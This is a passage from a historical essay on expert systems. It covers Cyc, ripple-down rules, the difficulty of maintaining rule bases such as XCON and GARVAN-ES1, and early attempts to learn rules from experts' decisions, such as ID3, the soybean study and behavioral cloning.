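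Engineers could choose, to some extent, which of these failures they got. A rule with many conditions, such as MYCIN's five-part rule for bacteroides, stays silent unless everything matches, so a rule base made of such rules leaves visible gaps. A general rule covers more cases, including some that it gets wrong. Users naturally prefer a program that answers more often, which pushes engineers toward the invisible kind of failure. (A language model, which nearly always produces some answer, is an extreme case.)

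A rule telling MYCIN to recommend fluids whenever it finds cholera would fix the cholera mistake. But the program would still contain nothing about fluid loss, so it would make the same mistake with the next disease that kills through fluid loss. In a letter to Feigenbaum and the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, McCarthy (1987) asked whether engineers could tell MYCIN about events in time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it from scratch. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, to which they could move the old rules more or less intact.

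### Cyc and the missing common sense

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes expert systems as highly competent within their specialty but failing abruptly outside it. People's performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out. An expert system for skin disease has no such general knowledge, so given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, it might conclude that the car has measles.

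One of their examples is a program that schedules the machines in a factory. Suppose somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people could work out that the machine can still mill large parts but that small ones might fall through the hole, even if they had never imagined such an accident. The program can't reason about the hole because it treats the machine as a single item that is either available or not.

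Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligent behavior in unexpected situations requires the ability to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and to draw analogies to specific knowledge from distant fields. They saw no conflict with Feigenbaum's earlier argument that a program's power comes from specialist knowledge, because they still thought most of it did. They called the new claim a hypothesis because, they admitted, they had less evidence for it.

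The remedy was Cyc, which Lenat had started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The plan was to write down by hand the common sense that people share. To find it, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd took encyclopedia articles and other short texts and encoded both what each text stated and what its author had assumed the reader knew (*CYC*, 1985). For example, someone who reads "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To make the same inference, a program needs to be given the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that they have to be alive to be aware of anything, and that news about famous people travels, especially to their enemies.

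To their credit, Lenat and colleagues made predictions that others could check. In 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected this to fall to about one entry per ten articles after the first few thousand articles, and said that if it didn't, they would have to rethink how they organized the knowledge. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that fewer than a million frames, each a bundle of facts about one concept, would bring a significant improvement. They expected this to take a decade, $50 million and about 200 person-years of work. After that, they expected the program to learn faster by reading than people could teach it by hand.

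By the time of Lenat (1995), also titled *CYC*, the project had used about a century of labor and had roughly 100,000 general concepts, with a million hand-written statements about them. That was about half the expected labor for about a tenth of the planned million concepts, though the comparison is loose because the units had changed. A later column in Cognitive World put the total at 15 million pieces of knowledge, such as that someone who owns a thing also owns its parts. The engineers wrote down common sense on a very large scale, but Cyc did not switch to learning mainly by reading within the decade, and it never became the shared foundation for expert systems that its founders had planned. The column still discussed brittleness as a bottleneck that people were working to remove.

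McCarthy had doubted from the start that if-then rules were a suitable form for this kind of knowledge. When two objects collide, they often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise or to predict that a dog will hear an intruder on the gravel. A MYCIN-style rule contains the fact only as a step in one procedure, so an engineer would have to write it again for each purpose. Cyc's designers tried to avoid this by building a more flexible language for facts.

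### Warnings for unfamiliar cases

In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996), the computer scientist Paul Compton and his colleagues had a program warn its user whenever a case looked different from those it had handled before. This was much easier than giving the program common sense. They accepted that common sense would prevent some ridiculous mistakes, such as diagnosing pregnancy in a man because nobody had entered a rule that only women become pregnant. But programs also made stupid mistakes within their own specialty. Asking experts to fill every gap in advance was not a good solution, because most possible combinations of data never occur, and experts' answers become speculative when they have no experience of a case.

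One program used ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert corrects a wrong answer by adding an exception that applies only where that answer was given. For each sequence of rules that led to an answer, the program recorded the values it had seen for every item of data. Suppose all the patients who had reached a certain thyroid diagnosis by one sequence were between 20 and 70 years old. If the same sequence then gave that diagnosis for a four-year-old, the program would add a warning, without needing any information about why age might matter. If the expert accepted the diagnosis, the program would extend the recorded age range down to four. If not, the expert would add a rule, and the new rule would start its own record with this child.

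In an early trial, an expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every mistake it made, but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. To test the idea on more data, Compton and colleagues replaced the human expert with rules that a learning algorithm had produced, and started each time from an empty rule base.

| Task | Cases | Mistakes without a warning | Cases with a needless warning |
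|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 21,822 | 8% | about 15% |
| Chess endgame | 3,196 | 19% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 28% | 14% |

The thyroid result is good for such a simple method. A person would have had to check only 17% or 18% of the cases, and about 0.2% of all cases would have had an undetected mistake. But only about one warning in seven concerned a real mistake, and people who get that many false alarms may stop reading the warnings. The expert in the early trial said he could dismiss most of the needless warnings on obvious grounds, and Compton and colleagues proposed letting experts write rules to suppress them, but had not yet tested this.

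The mistakes the program missed are more worrying than they look from the average. Compton and colleagues examined the 47 missed thyroid cases by hand and found that nearly all involved near-normal results. One slightly abnormal value doesn't change the diagnosis, but several together can, and the program checked each value separately. Tic-tac-toe was the hardest task for the same reason: a cross in one square means little without the other eight. Checking pairs or triples of values would catch more of these cases, but it would also cause more false alarms, because many more combinations would be new to the program.

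## Why did rule bases become hard to maintain?

Engineers usually filled a gap in a rule base by adding a rule. This was easy because each rule is a separate statement, so they could add one without changing the others. Predicting the new rule's effects was much harder. Rules use one another's conclusions, so a new rule can change the answers to cases its author never considered, including answers that used to be right. Rule bases also had to be updated whenever the products or policies they described changed, as would any other store of the same knowledge.

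### How a true rule can spoil a right answer

Suppose an insurer builds a small expert system to respond to complaints about delays. It starts with three rules:

1. If the insurer paid a claim more than 30 days after receiving it, the payment was late.
2. If the payment was late, offer the customer $50.
3. If no other rule has offered the customer anything, send an apology.

A customer complains that a $4 refund on his premium took six weeks to arrive. Rule 1 covers only claims, so the program never concludes that the payment was late, and it sends him an apology. The insurer's best complaints handler would have done the same. Some months later, a manager wants slow refunds to appear in the monthly count of late payments, so an engineer adds a fourth rule:

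4. If the insurer sent a refund more than 30 days after it was due, the payment was late.

The new rule is true, and the engineer hasn't touched the first three. But if the same customer complained now, the program would offer him $50 because a $4 payment was late. Whoever wrote rule 2 was thinking of claims but didn't need to say so, because at the time only rule 1 could conclude that a payment was late. To fix this, the engineer has to split "late payment" into two facts, find every rule that uses the old one, and work out which of the two its author meant. That takes a minute with four rules, but it could take days with several thousand rules written by a dozen people.

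Engineers working on the Hubble Space Telescope had trouble maintaining a rule-based program that turned astronomers' observing requests into the details needed for scheduling. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) explains that the program went into use in December 1985, and that eight months later its main developer handed it over to a colleague who had had little to do with it. The rules were grouped into files by purpose, so all the rules for merging exposures were together. A maintainer adding another had plenty of examples to copy, but the files didn't show which other rules would react to the facts that the new rule created or deleted.

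Lindenmayer and her colleagues proposed a tool to map these connections, though they had not yet built it when they published the idea. It would draw an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first could create a fact that appeared in the second's conditions. In the insurer's system, an arrow would lead from rule 4 to rule 2, which is the warning the engineer needed. Deleting a fact is harder to trace because it can affect every rule that was waiting for that fact. A rule base with *n* rules has at most *n*² arrows, including arrows from a rule to itself, so a system with 6,000 rules could have up to 36 million. The share that exist measures how entangled the rules are. The map would show only what a change might affect, so someone would still have to judge whether each effect was right.

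When two rules matched, R1 applied the narrower one, which created another hidden connection between its rules. A new rule with many conditions could override an older one in situations nobody had considered.

### XCON after seven years

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years R1, by then called XCON, had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it.

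RIME was short for "R1's implicit made explicit." Much of what determined XCON's behavior was not written down in any one rule but depended on which other rules happened to match and which of them was narrower. An engineer who knew the program's history could allow for this, but a newcomer had to reconstruct it. *RIME* (Bachant, 1988) describes the project as a programming methodology to help engineers design an expert system, and as a step toward a tool that would collect the knowledge automatically. Digital used XCON daily, Bachant wrote, but did not yet understand the program's task well enough to design such a tool. One would expect a company not to quite know what its program did, even after years of successful use, when the rule base had grown one correction at a time.

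The maintainers also divided XCON's rules into modules so that each person could specialize in some of the products. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) attribute this partly to Digital's product knowledge having become too complex for one person to maintain. Soloway and his colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing the new version, so their paper can't show whether RIME made maintenance easier.

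Even a perfectly organized rule base would have needed a lot of work at Digital, because the company kept bringing out new products whose components and constraints someone had to describe. The figure of 50% a year doesn't separate this work from repairs to rules that were wrong from the beginning or that a later rule had broken, so it is weak evidence that rules themselves were the problem.

Wright and colleagues dealt with the first kind of change at AT&T, where they built PROSE, a program for configuring telephone equipment. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, but the timing of the changes, which the engineers didn't control, bothered them more than the rate. If PROSE couldn't produce a valid order for a new product when it went on sale, the program was not much use to the people selling that product.

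PROSE's engineers responded by keeping the facts about products in one place, separate from the rest of the program, in a language that could detect many contradictions before anyone used the new version. For example, two kinds of circuit pack had to share the seven slots on one type of shelf, so the engineers recorded that the number of one kind could not exceed seven minus the number of the other. The language could often flag a later entry that conflicted with this limit. The engineers thought this approach made PROSE much easier to maintain, although they were reporting on their own product. They also asked the designers for early notice of changes, because the language couldn't detect upcoming ones, such as AT&T's release of a shelf with eight slots.

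### A rule base that kept growing when its subject stood still

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, provided a cleaner test of how much maintenance comes from repair. It added comments to thyroid blood tests to help family doctors interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Richards (2009) notes in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that a contemporary review counted it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use.

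Paul Compton, who maintained the program, recalled in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (Compton, 2013) that its knowledge base doubled in size in four years while accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. At 6,000 interpretations a year, that would mean about 18 wrong comments instead of 240. But the program eventually had some 650 rules for 60 diagnoses, and an engineer could add only about two rules a day.

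The rule base kept growing even though the laboratory equipment that supplied the program's data did not change during the project, as Menzies (1996) points out in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*. The maintainers always found another important insight, mistake or addition. Rules that had started out short and separate became long and confusing as people added conditions to them over several years.

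Menzies plotted the size of the rule base to see whether it would ever have been finished. Slowing growth might have meant that it was approaching a complete account of thyroid reports, but the data fitted steady growth with no foreseeable end about equally well. The system went out of use before more data could settle the question. Even if growth was slowing, the rule base would have taken many years to complete.

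### Experts justify their conclusions

In *Diabetes expert systems* (1990), Compton and his colleague Bob Jansen argued that the trouble with GARVAN-ES1 started with engineers misunderstanding what experts told them. Engineers thought the expert was describing how she had reached a conclusion. Compton and Jansen thought experts never do this, but instead justify the conclusion in a way that depends on the situation, including which other conclusions the listener might have in mind.

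Richards uses animals to illustrate the method that came out of this argument. Croaking is a good reason to call an animal a frog rather than a leopard, but not rather than a toad. Someone who says "because it croaks" has given a good answer to one question, but an engineer who writes down "if it croaks, it is a frog" has turned that answer into a bad general rule. When the first toad comes up, the engineer adds a condition, and after enough similar animals the rule is long and nobody remembers what each condition was for.

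Compton and Jansen considered experts' justifications accurate and adequate in context, and thought the difficulty came from taking them out of that context. This is a more favorable view of experts than Nisbett and Wilson's, which is that people often give plausible reasons that had little to do with what they did. The two views are compatible, because a pathologist may give a medically sound reason that wasn't what led her to the diagnosis. That reason is good enough for a program that only has to reach the same diagnosis.

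GARVAN-ES1's growth doesn't prove the argument by itself, because a rule base can also grow as rare situations turn up, as R1's did, even if every expert's statement is true in general. Menzies cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Mildred Shaw, who had several geologists each build a model of the same subject, then review one another's models and, twelve weeks later, their own. One geologist understood only about three-fifths of what she had put in her own model, and she agreed with 8.3% of a colleague's. A small group of geologists can't show that experts never explain how they think, but the results suggest that an expert's statements can lose much of their meaning within a few months, even for the person who made them.

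### Ripple-down rules, step by step

Compton and Jansen's remedy was ripple-down rules, which confine each correction to the place where the wrong answer arose. For each rule, the program also stores the case that prompted it, called the cornerstone case, and uses that case to check later rules. The expert adds the rules herself, usually without a knowledge engineer.

Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* works through real cases from a version of GARVAN-ES1 that Compton rebuilt in this way. Three patients' cases show how it works. T3 is a thyroid hormone, FTI estimates how much of another thyroid hormone is available to the body, and TSH makes the thyroid produce more hormone. The diagnoses have code numbers.

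| Case | T3 | FTI | TSH | Is the patient ill? | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | low | normal | yes | 32 |
| 25 | low | low | high | no | 11 |
| 41 | low | low | high | yes | 15 |

The program starts with a default rule that there is no thyroid disorder. This is wrong for case 2, so the expert adds an exception that gives diagnosis 32 if T3 and FTI are both low. Case 2 becomes the new rule's cornerstone case.

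Then case 25 arrives, also with low T3 and FTI, so the program gives diagnosis 32, but the expert wants 11. She has to choose a feature that distinguishes this patient from case 2, and she chooses the high TSH. The program attaches "if TSH is high, the diagnosis is 11" as an exception to the rule for 32. Case 2 has a normal TSH, so it keeps its diagnosis, and case 25 becomes the cornerstone case for the new rule.

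Case 41 also has low T3, low FTI and high TSH, so the program gives it diagnosis 11. The expert says it should be 15. The program shows her case 25, the only earlier case diagnosed by the same rule, and lists how the two patients differ. "TSH is high" would fail the check as a condition for her new rule, because it is also true of case 25 and would change a diagnosis she had already approved. She chooses "the patient is ill" instead. The patient in case 25 isn't ill and keeps diagnosis 11, so the program attaches the new rule as an exception to the rule for 11.

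The new rule is just "if the patient is ill, the diagnosis is 15." This would be absurd as a general statement about thyroid tests, and in an ordinary rule base it would also match the patient in case 2, who is ill and should have diagnosis 32. Here it can't affect case 2, because the program considers it only for patients with low T3, low FTI and high TSH. The expert didn't have to mention those conditions, or even think about them, because the program kept the context in which her reason was a good one.

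Compton's rebuilt version had about 550 rules instead of 650, and they were simpler. He could also add them faster, at ten an hour instead of about two a day. Some of this improvement probably came from doing the job a second time, since the old system had years of collected cases and people knew what a good answer looked like. But the increase is around fortyfold for an eight-hour day, and familiarity seems unlikely to account for all of it.

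The check guarantees only that the stored cases keep their diagnoses. Other patients who were ill and used to get diagnosis 11 will now get 15, whether or not that's right for them. Still, a bad rule affects only patients who would otherwise have had one particular rule's answer. If two cases have identical data but the expert wants different diagnoses, no rule can separate them until she finds another piece of information to record.

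Keeping corrections local also leads to repetition. If illness changes the diagnosis in five parts of the rule base, the expert may have to add the same correction five times. Richards gives the example of a program that names five animals with five rules. To make it also classify each animal as a mammal or an amphibian, its owner has to override every rule, which brings the total to ten. A later version of the method lets several rules give separate conclusions about the same case, and needs only eight rules. This version helps less with a change that affects everything at once. If the laboratory bought a machine with a different normal range for TSH, correcting the effects one patient at a time would be a terrible way to handle the change.

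### Sixteen thousand rules

Compton and his colleagues later used the method at a much larger scale. Pacific Knowledge Systems sold a program, Labwizard, that let pathologists write their own rules for commenting on test results. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules*, a 2006 paper by Compton and three coauthors, gives data from one large private laboratory. Over 29 months, its pathologists added 16,558 rules while the program interpreted 6,302,456 cases. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, gives the same totals and puts the time spent adding rules at 353 hours. That is 77 seconds per rule, or about 12 hours a month for the whole laboratory.

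Those 77 seconds don't include the time the pathologist spends checking reports or the work of connecting Labwizard to the laboratory's other software. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, explains that by the time she decides to add a rule, she has already noticed what is special about the case. She only has to select that feature on the screen, and perhaps another to distinguish the case from an earlier one. The appendix also calls connecting the software a major issue whenever a customer installs the program. But adding the rule itself had become much faster. With GARVAN-ES1, it had taken about half a day for someone who already understood the subject.

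The number of rules depended heavily on who wrote them. Two pathologists in the same specialty wrote 1,036 and 9,307. Feigenbaum had thought that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional, which suggests that a field contains a certain amount of knowledge for the engineer to capture. If so, the two totals should have been closer. One pathologist may have wanted much more specific comments than the other, seen more varied patients, or repeated herself more often. We can't tell which from the totals alone. Whatever the reason, the size of a rule base seems a poor guide to how much of a subject it covers.

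The slides give error rates of 0.2% and 1.3%, with a question mark after the word "error." The study counted a comment as accurate if the expert in charge of the rules approved it. This is a sensible way to judge whether the program does what the pathologist wants, which is what matters for maintenance. Approval doesn't show that another pathologist would have agreed, or that the comment helped the patient. The researchers also had a financial interest. Members of the group behind an earlier ripple-down rules system founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, and Compton has a small shareholding in it. The counts of rules and cases came from the program's own logs, so they are less open to wishful thinking than a judgment of quality.

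Ripple-down rules made maintenance quick but didn't eliminate it. The appendix describes one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its owners spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and 10 hours or less in each later year. Pathologists could do this as a small part of their normal work, whereas maintaining XCON took a whole team.

### What ended the early systems?

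If tangled rules had been the main reason companies gave up on expert systems, most of the systems that disappeared should have become too inaccurate or too expensive to keep. Gill tested something close to this in a survey, *Early Expert Systems* (Gill, 1995). He tracked down by telephone an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalog and recorded in detail what had happened to each by 1992. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

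Most of the systems that disappeared had not failed technically or economically. Gill found that management problems mattered more: users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep the system's developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities shifted. This counts against the simplest explanation, that rule bases grew too complex to maintain, because a company that loses interest in a project will abandon it however well organized its rules are.

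Gill's categories overlap, though. Suppose a company's only knowledge engineer leaves, and her replacement can't work out what a new rule will affect. The company stops updating the system and, a year later, stops using it. A manager answering Gill's telephone survey might reasonably blame the departure. But the company could have kept using the system if someone else had been able to understand her rules, which is what the Hubble team tried to ensure when their developer moved on. So two of Gill's four causes, the loss of developers and the difficult move to maintenance, may partly reflect how hard rule bases were to change, though his survey doesn't show how much.

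The history of ripple-down rules supports Gill in one respect. Nearly all the industrial systems listed in the appendix were promoted by a key person who had worked with the method before, so easy maintenance was apparently not enough to get the method adopted. It wasn't always enough to keep a system in use either. St. Vincent's Hospital in Sydney began using PEIRS in 1991 to comment on chemical pathology results. A trainee pathologist wrote its roughly 2,000 rules, and according to Menzies the users had a permanent budget item for changing them. The hospital stopped using PEIRS in 1995 because its new information system couldn't send cases to PEIRS or receive its comments.

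## What happened when systems learned from experts' decisions instead of their rules?

Even ripple-down rules required the expert to give a reason each time she corrected the program, and other researchers tried to do without her reasons. An expert who can't state her rules can still make decisions, and a program might be able to work out rules from a record of those decisions. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), Donald Michie, who led a machine intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, presented this as the way around Feigenbaum's bottleneck. He pointed out that experts mostly train apprentices by taking them through a well-chosen series of cases, rather than by reciting rules. His laboratory's tests had also convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. If so, interviews would fail on the hard problems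 where expert systems would be most useful. By 1985 his laboratory was building all its expert systems from examples.

### How a program gets rules from cases

Michie thought every commercially viable tool of this kind relied on ID3, an algorithm by Ross Quinlan. ID3 starts with a list of past cases, each described by the same attributes and labeled with the expert's decision. It uses these cases to build a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a decision.

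Suppose the insurer lists six complaints and records whether each customer lost money, whether they waited more than 30 days, and whether they complained by phone or letter. Three customers had lost money, and the handler paid two of them. She paid none of the other three. Four customers had waited more than 30 days, and she paid two of those. ID3 compares how well each attribute separates the paid complaints from the rest, and makes "did the customer lose money?" the first question. The handler paid nobody who hadn't lost money, so ID3 next considers only the three who had. The two she paid had waited more than 30 days and the third hadn't, so delay becomes the second question. The finished tree classifies a complaint as one to pay if the customer lost money and waited more than 30 days. It doesn't use the contact method, and the handler never had to state a rule.

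ID3 built a decision tree from a small sample of a large collection of cases and tested it on the rest. It then added the cases the tree got wrong to the sample and built a new tree from scratch. Michie noted that this shocks people, who prefer to patch a theory when it fails. But rebuilding avoids the layers of corrections that had made XCON hard to follow.

Quinlan's most striking result came from a chess endgame with a king and rook against a king and knight. The task was to recognize positions where the side with the rook could force checkmate or the capture of the knight within two of its own moves. Chess masters can take half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan's program ID3 built an accurate decision tree from 715 positions in 34 seconds. He had spent months writing an equally accurate program by hand, and it ran five times slower than the tree.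 The 34 seconds don't include the human work of choosing the 49 attributes that described each position, which Michie acknowledged was considerable.

When Michie's colleagues showed the tree to a chess master, he could not understand any of it. Michie thought this might not matter in some applications but was alarming in, say, the control software for a nuclear power station. His group responded by dividing each problem into small parts and learning a separate rule for each part. One system built this way, WILLARD, forecast severe thunderstorms using 30 rules learned from about 140 examples, out of nine million possible situations. Another diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers and agreed with the expert it copied on all 30 test cases. Michie was a director of the company that sold these tools, so he had a reason to choose flattering cases.

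### The soybean study

The best-known comparison of the two approaches used soybean diseases. In *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules Versus Computer Induction from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980), two computer scientists at the University of Illinois built two rule bases. They based one on plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make diagnoses, and produced the other by running a learning program called AQ11 on 290 diagnosed cases of 15 diseases. They then tested both on 340 other cases.

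Michalski, Davis and colleagues gave the experts' rules a fairly flexible form. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, they work through the rule for powdery mildew. It has three important signs (a date in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaf) and two confirming signs (low rainfall and normal or higher temperature). The important signs contribute 80% of the score and the confirming signs 20%. A plant with all three important signs but only one confirming sign scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system reports the disease with the highest score, plus any others that score within 0.2 of it, provided they reach a minimum of 0.65.

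The learned rules put the right disease first in 97.6% of the 340 cases, against 71.8% for the experts' rules, or about 8 mistakes instead of 96. But the experts' rules included the right disease somewhere on their list in 96.9% of cases, against 100% for the learned rules, and both lists averaged nearly three diseases. So the pathologists had mostly named the right signs, and their rules went wrong in ranking similar diseases. This fits the Stanford group's observation that experts find it hard to put numbers on evidence. The researchers may also be partly to blame, because they assumed that the 80–20 split would suit every disease.

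An earlier trial by the same group had a similar result. According to Michie, the program learned from 307 cases of 19 diseases and misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, were right 83% of the time. He worked hard to improve them and got to 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his own reference. The two trials seem to have used mostly the same cases, though the later one left out four rare diseases, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

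Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that the learning program, AQ11, started with background knowledge about the field that experts had supplied, so the study compared expert knowledge plus learning with expert knowledge alone. This objection is fair. The study shows that cases can add a lot to what experts say, but it doesn't show that a program can do without experts.

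The experts' rules may also have contained errors. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried to reproduce the study from a public copy of the data, and Bloedorn (1992) sent her findings to the copy's maintainers in *Soybean data explanation*. The experts' rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test cases had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall and the learned rule required normal or low rainfall, so at least one of the rules, or the data, was wrong. Edwards couldn't reproduce the published results even for simple rules. But the public copy clearly differed from the original. It listed 144 plants as having normal stems and also having fallen over, apparently because someone had swapped "yes" and "no." Edwards couldn't tell which rainfall figures were right.

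A learned rule can also score well on the test cases without making sense. Purple seed stain is a disease that turns seeds purple, and one condition for it that Michalski and colleagues give as an example is purple seeds found in September or October. The learned rule can be met in two ways, and the second accepts any plant with normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whatever their color. This probably worked because no other disease in the training cases looked like that. A grower whose plants had another seed disease with the same signs would get the wrong answer.

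### Could experts choose the examples?

Brian Bloomfield of the Open University asked in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* why an expert who can't explain her expertise should be able to choose a set of examples that contains it. She also has to choose the attributes that describe each example, and may leave out one that she uses without noticing. Including an irrelevant attribute can do harm too. If every patient in a small set has a different age, age alone identifies every diagnosis in the set, but it will be useless for the next patient. An expert would probably notice that problem, but Bloomfield worried about irrelevant attributes that sound more plausible.

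He tested Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on Quinlan's work, with ten points on a graph. Each point had X and Y values and a label for whether it lay on the line where X equals Y. The program divided the graph into rectangles and labeled each one "yes" or "no" but never found that rule. Its labels were right for the ten points but would be wrong for many others. He also reported that adding one example could sometimes produce a very different decision tree.

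Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was "not an assumption, but a regular empirical finding," and cited the early soybean trial. They also thought the graph test was unfair, because no rule, learned or handwritten, can use ideas that its language lacks. They said the program would have succeeded if Bloomfield had included "X equals Y" as an attribute. That's true, but anyone who thinks of including that attribute has already found the rule. More convincingly, they argued that learning from cases often helps an expert notice which attributes are missing or useless. They had seen this in practice, though one of them was selling the program and so had a financial interest in the claim.

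With hospital records, researchers didn't need to ask an expert to choose the cases. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) used data on patients in Ljubljana, Yugoslavia, in three areas of cancer medicine. The program learned rules from 70% of the patients in each area, and the researchers tested those rules on the rest. They also tried keeping only the broadest rule for each diagnosis.

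| Task | Patients | All rules | Broadest rules only | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from lymph-node X-rays | 148 | 81% | 82% | 85% (estimated) |
| Whether breast cancer would return | 286 | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| Where a cancer had started | 339 | 39% | 29% | 42% |

The researchers concluded that the program performed about as well as human experts, which is reasonable but less impressive for breast cancer than it sounds. The cancer did not return in about 70% of those patients, so predicting no recurrence for every patient would have been more accurate than both the program and the specialists. Discarding most of the rules did not reduce accuracy in the first two tasks, which suggests that many of the narrow rules described chance features of a few patients. In the third task, which had 22 possible locations and only a few patients for some of them, keeping the narrow rules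 raised accuracy by ten percentage points. A program that learns from cases therefore can't treat all rare patterns as noise, because some are the kind of exception McDermott spent months collecting for R1.

### Fourteen students and their rules

Ben-David and Mandel wanted a comparison in which the learning program had no expert knowledge. They asked business students to grade up to 100 imaginary lecturers from scores on four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude to students. Each quality and the final grade had five possible levels. Each student then wrote rules to reproduce their own grades. Most finished the grading in under 20 minutes, but writing the rules took most of them over an hour. Only 14 of the 39 students completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

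The researchers trained a neural network and two other models on 70% of each student's grades, then tested these models and the student's own rules on the remaining 30%. They measured mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades. The students' rules had an average error of 1.27, against 0.32 for the network, so the rules typically missed by a little over one grade and the network by about half a grade. The network beat the rules for all 14 students. Ordinary regression, which gives each quality a weight and adds up the results, had an average error of 0.53.

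On average, the students' rules predicted their own grades less accurately than a single fixed grade would have. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so giving every lecturer the average grade would have produced an error of about 0.98. Each student had only about 13 rules to cover 625 possible combinations of scores, and the rules contradicted themselves more than twice as often as the grades did.

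Ben-David and Mandel were cautious about what this meant. The task was simple and may not have needed expertise. There were only a few students, and they knew lecturers well but weren't trained decision-makers. They may also have made little effort because the people they were judging were imaginary. Most importantly, the researchers counted each student's first attempt as final, whereas a knowledge engineer would have shown the student where the rules went wrong and asked for corrections. R1 would also have looked terrible if Digital had judged it on McDermott's first 250 rules. The experiment is good evidence that people describe their own judgments badly when they write rules without help, but it tells us little about what a knowledge engineer could have got from them.

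### Models that outperform the judge

The students' grades were the standard of success, so a model could at best match them. When researchers can check judgments against what happened, a model of a person sometimes does better than that person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied clinical psychologists who had used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each psychologist's judgments, using the method that Slovic applied to stockbrokers, and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The equations were generally more accurate than the psychologists they were based on, even when he fitted an equation to a small set of cases and tested it on new ones.

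The usual explanation is that the equation removes inconsistency. Suppose a psychologist would normally rate a patient's risk at 6 out of 10, but says 4 when she is tired and 8 after seeing a similar patient who did badly. An equation fitted to hundreds of her judgments averages out these variations and gives 6 every time. If her normal way of weighing the evidence is sound, the equation will be closer to the truth than she is on most days. But if she said 8 because the patient mentioned something that the test didn't measure, the equation discards useful information. Goldberg's results suggest that, for these psychologists, removing the inconsistency improved accuracy more than losing any such information reduced it.

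The psychologist Robyn Dawes found a problem with this explanation. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he reviewed several situations in which he chose the weights at random, making sure only that each factor counted in the right direction. These equations did better than the judges, and even better than the equations fitted to the judges' decisions. Consistency must still help, since an equation with random weights is perfectly consistent. But if random weights work better than the judge's, copying her weights wasn't what made the model good. Dawes later showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that giving every factor the same weight also beat human intuition at predicting numerical outcomes.

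The judge may still be needed, because someone has to know which factors matter and in which direction. Michie thought the same about his tools. He wrote that experts had no trouble saying which measurements were relevant, however badly they stated whole rules, although they usually included some unnecessary ones. A simple sum also works best when more of a factor is always better or always worse. It would miss the stockbrokers' habit of giving more weight to heavy trading when earnings were rising.

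### Learning to fly

A diagnosis doesn't affect the next patient's symptoms, but each of the hundreds of decisions involved in flying a plane affects what the pilot has to deal with next. Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie tried to teach a program this kind of skill in *Learning to Fly* (1992), an early example of behavioral cloning, which trains a program to copy the action an expert took in each recorded situation.

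*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew straight, made two turns, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Each time a pilot moved a control, the simulator recorded the new setting along with the plane's position, angles, speeds and other measurements. Because people take a second or more to react, it paired each action with the state of the plane a little earlier. A flight could produce up to 1,000 actions, and the full set had about 90,000.

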